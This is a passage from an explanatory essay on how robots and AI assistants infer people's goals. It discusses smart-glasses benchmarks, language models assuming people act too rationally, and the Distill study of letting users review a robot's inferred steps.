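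I would not take this as evidence that asking real people is harmful, because DeepSeek was an unreliable substitute for a person. Its answers often listed the goals, but some included false statements or described the robot's incomplete list of goals as complete. People answering questions about their own kitchens might be vague or impatient, but they would seldom be wrong about what they want. The goals were random combinations of facts, so the models couldn't use knowledge of what people usually want. All the models were also small by current standards.

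Still, this kind of mistake is easy to imagine at home. A person's plan has many effects that aren't part of her goal, and a model has to tell them apart from the goal itself. If someone moves a vase from a shelf to the table to reach a book, she may not care where the vase ends up. A robot that counted "vase on the table" among her goals might put it back there every time she tidied it away.

### Choosing a goal from a list and writing one

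Unlike a planning puzzle, which has a fixed vocabulary of possible facts, a device that observes someone's day has to generate its own description of her goal. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with smart glasses in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They had 348 people act out short scripts in kitchens, offices, gyms and other places, producing 3,477 recordings. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and then looks at a second item. The recorded goal is to look up whether the second item can be recycled.

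In the multiple-choice test, a model picks the wearer's goal from four options. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people chose correctly 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. With less similar options, the figures were 97 and 91 per cent. This comparison used a subset of recordings in which sight and sound were enough to work out the goal.

Models did far worse when they had to write the goal themselves than when they chose from given options. On the full set of recordings, GPT-4.1 chose the right option 88 per cent of the time but scored 0.55 for the goals it wrote. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, chose correctly 72 per cent of the time and scored 0.25. A language model scored each written goal 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. When it compared two goals, its judgements matched those of human raters about as often as the raters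 agreed with each other.

Veerabadran and colleagues describe the 0.55 as producing relevant goals 55 per cent of the time. That is a little loose, since 40 per cent very relevant and 30 per cent borderline goals would give the same score, but the gap between the two tests is large either way. A list of four guarantees that the true goal is among the candidates, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. CLIPS had the same advantage with its lists of 4 to 12 goals. A high score on a list is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do in a home, where nobody supplies one. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher on both tests.

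Some errors began before the model reasoned about goals. In one recording, a man said he was looking for his keys, but the speech software returned an empty transcript and the model missed his goal. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for such glasses in which a planner uses the predicted goal to propose the next step. In that design, a missed remark could lead to a series of sensible steps towards something the user didn't want.

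The benchmark also includes only moments when the wearer wants help, so it can't measure how often a model would invent a goal for someone who is just looking at her recycling.

### Mistakes that look like choices

Inferring a goal requires assumptions about how people behave, and language models tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do. In 2024, researchers asked GPT-4o and four other models to predict the choices people had made in nearly 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $7. A perfectly rational person, as defined here, would always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only about 0.6 with people's choices.

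The same researchers also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also seem to expect too much consistency from each other, so a robot that does the same may misread someone much as a guest would.

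We can see the effect in the sofa example, where a person is either boxing up her books or packing for a weekend. Suppose she puts three books in the box and then, distracted, a coat. Earlier we put the chance that someone boxing up books would add something else at 10 per cent. A robot that expects nearly perfect behaviour might put it at 1 per cent.

| | After three books | After three books and a coat |
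|---|---|---|
| Robot that allows for slips (10%) | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Robot that hardly allows for them (1%) | 0.94 | 0.18 |

The figures are the probability that she is boxing up books. The strict robot gains almost nothing while she makes no mistakes. If she makes one mistake, the robot becomes 82 per cent sure that she is packing for a weekend. If she then says "pass that from the sofa", it brings another coat.

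Milli and colleagues prove that a robot avoids this problem if it ignores prior probabilities and picks whatever preferences make the person's orders most likely. Misjudging how error-prone she is then changes only the scale of its estimate, so it chooses the same actions. The proof covers preferences that can take any size but doesn't carry over to a short list of goals. Even if packing and boxing up books start out equally likely, the strict robot favours packing after the coat and the tolerant one favours boxing up books.

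A robot that allows for random slips can still infer the wrong goal. Suppose someone has forgotten where the scissors are and keeps looking in the wrong drawer. Her behaviour is sensible given what she believes, but a robot that assumes she knows where everything is will conclude that she wants something else from that drawer, and will become more certain each time she looks there. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists noisily rational models, like the one Milli and colleagues use, among the standard assumptions about people that have limits and need alternatives. To avoid this mistake, the robot would have to infer her beliefs as well as her goal.

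In some agents, a language model replaces a hand-built model of the person, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. If the language model predicts only efficient actions for each goal, a clumsy person's actions may best match the wrong goal. CLIPS is less prone to this error because it allows for people acting inefficiently.

It isn't clear whether current models still assume that people act rationally. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default when making their own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Both studies concern how models choose, and a model could choose rationally while still predicting that a tired person will put a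 coat in with the books.

### Showing the person the goal

With an intent-first method, a person can correct any of these errors before the robot moves, because the method states the goals it infers. If she sees "vase on the table" in the list and doesn't want that, she can cross it out. A direct method goes straight from words to actions, so she has nothing to check until the robot moves.

In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) tested an interface built on this idea. Users describe a task in ordinary language and then lay it out as a list of robot actions. A program removes the steps that later ones imply, since a robot told to deliver ibuprofen doesn't need to be told to pick it up. Users can put back any step they care about. For each remaining step, they say whether they want that particular action or only its result, and then they mark which steps can happen in any order.

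Listing too many steps can mislead a robot just as leaving things out can. Suppose a nurse tells it to fetch medicine, go to room 1201 and hand the medicine to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will still walk to the empty room before coming back. The nurse named the room only because she expected the patient to be there.

Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online for simulated deliveries in a hospital. About half had a set task, to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and the others chose their own. The program cut the lists by about half, from 9.5 steps to 4.5 for the set task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for the open one. The set-task figures cover only the 21 people whose instructions completed both deliveries. Li and Porfirio then shuffled the items around the hospital and planned the robot's route again to see how well the instructions would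 work if things had moved.

| Robot actions needed after the shuffle | Set task | Open task |
|---|---|---|
| User's original list | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| After the program removed steps | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| After the user's review and choice of actions or results | 17.8 | 9.5 |

Most of the saving came from the program. Asking people whether they wanted an action or a result added a little to the saving on the set task. The further change on the open task was too small to distinguish from chance.

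The users' corrections are more relevant to wrongly inferred goals. On the set task, 18 per cent of users put back at least one step that the program had removed, and 40 per cent did so on tasks of their own. The program could identify unnecessary steps, but not which of them users wanted anyway. One participant, who had learned that people make mistakes when instructions aren't specific, wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". Another wanted the patient to get the medicine before the doctor got the file, although the set task didn't specify an order. An agent that inferred only the final result would have overridden both preferences.

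User review did not catch every error. After the program shortened the lists for the set task, 21 of 28 achieved both deliveries, and the number was still 21 after users reviewed them. One possible reason is that the screens show only the results of steps on the list, so a user who had forgotten the X-ray file would have had to remember it unaided. If so, showing users a goal should help them catch invented goals, which they can see and cross out, more than it helps them notice missing ones.

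Distill tests only part of the argument for showing people an inferred goal. Its program works from steps the users wrote themselves and doesn't infer an unstated purpose. Li and Porfirio tried using language models to remove steps but found them unreliable without more knowledge of how intentions relate to actions, so they used fixed rules. The deliveries were also simulated, so mistakes had no real consequences, and people may check more carefully when the medicine is real.

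Five screens would also be absurd for "pass that from the sofa". At home, the check could be one sentence: "You're packing for a weekend, so I'll bring the coat." This takes her as long to hear as a clarifying question, a few seconds, but she doesn't have to reply if it is right. It is also more useful than "I'll bring the coat" because it gives the reason. If she is boxing up books, she can correct the goal once, and the robot won't go on to bring her scarf and gloves. The robot can speak while it is already moving to get a coat, but it should wait for her answer before it throws something away or opens a door to a guest.
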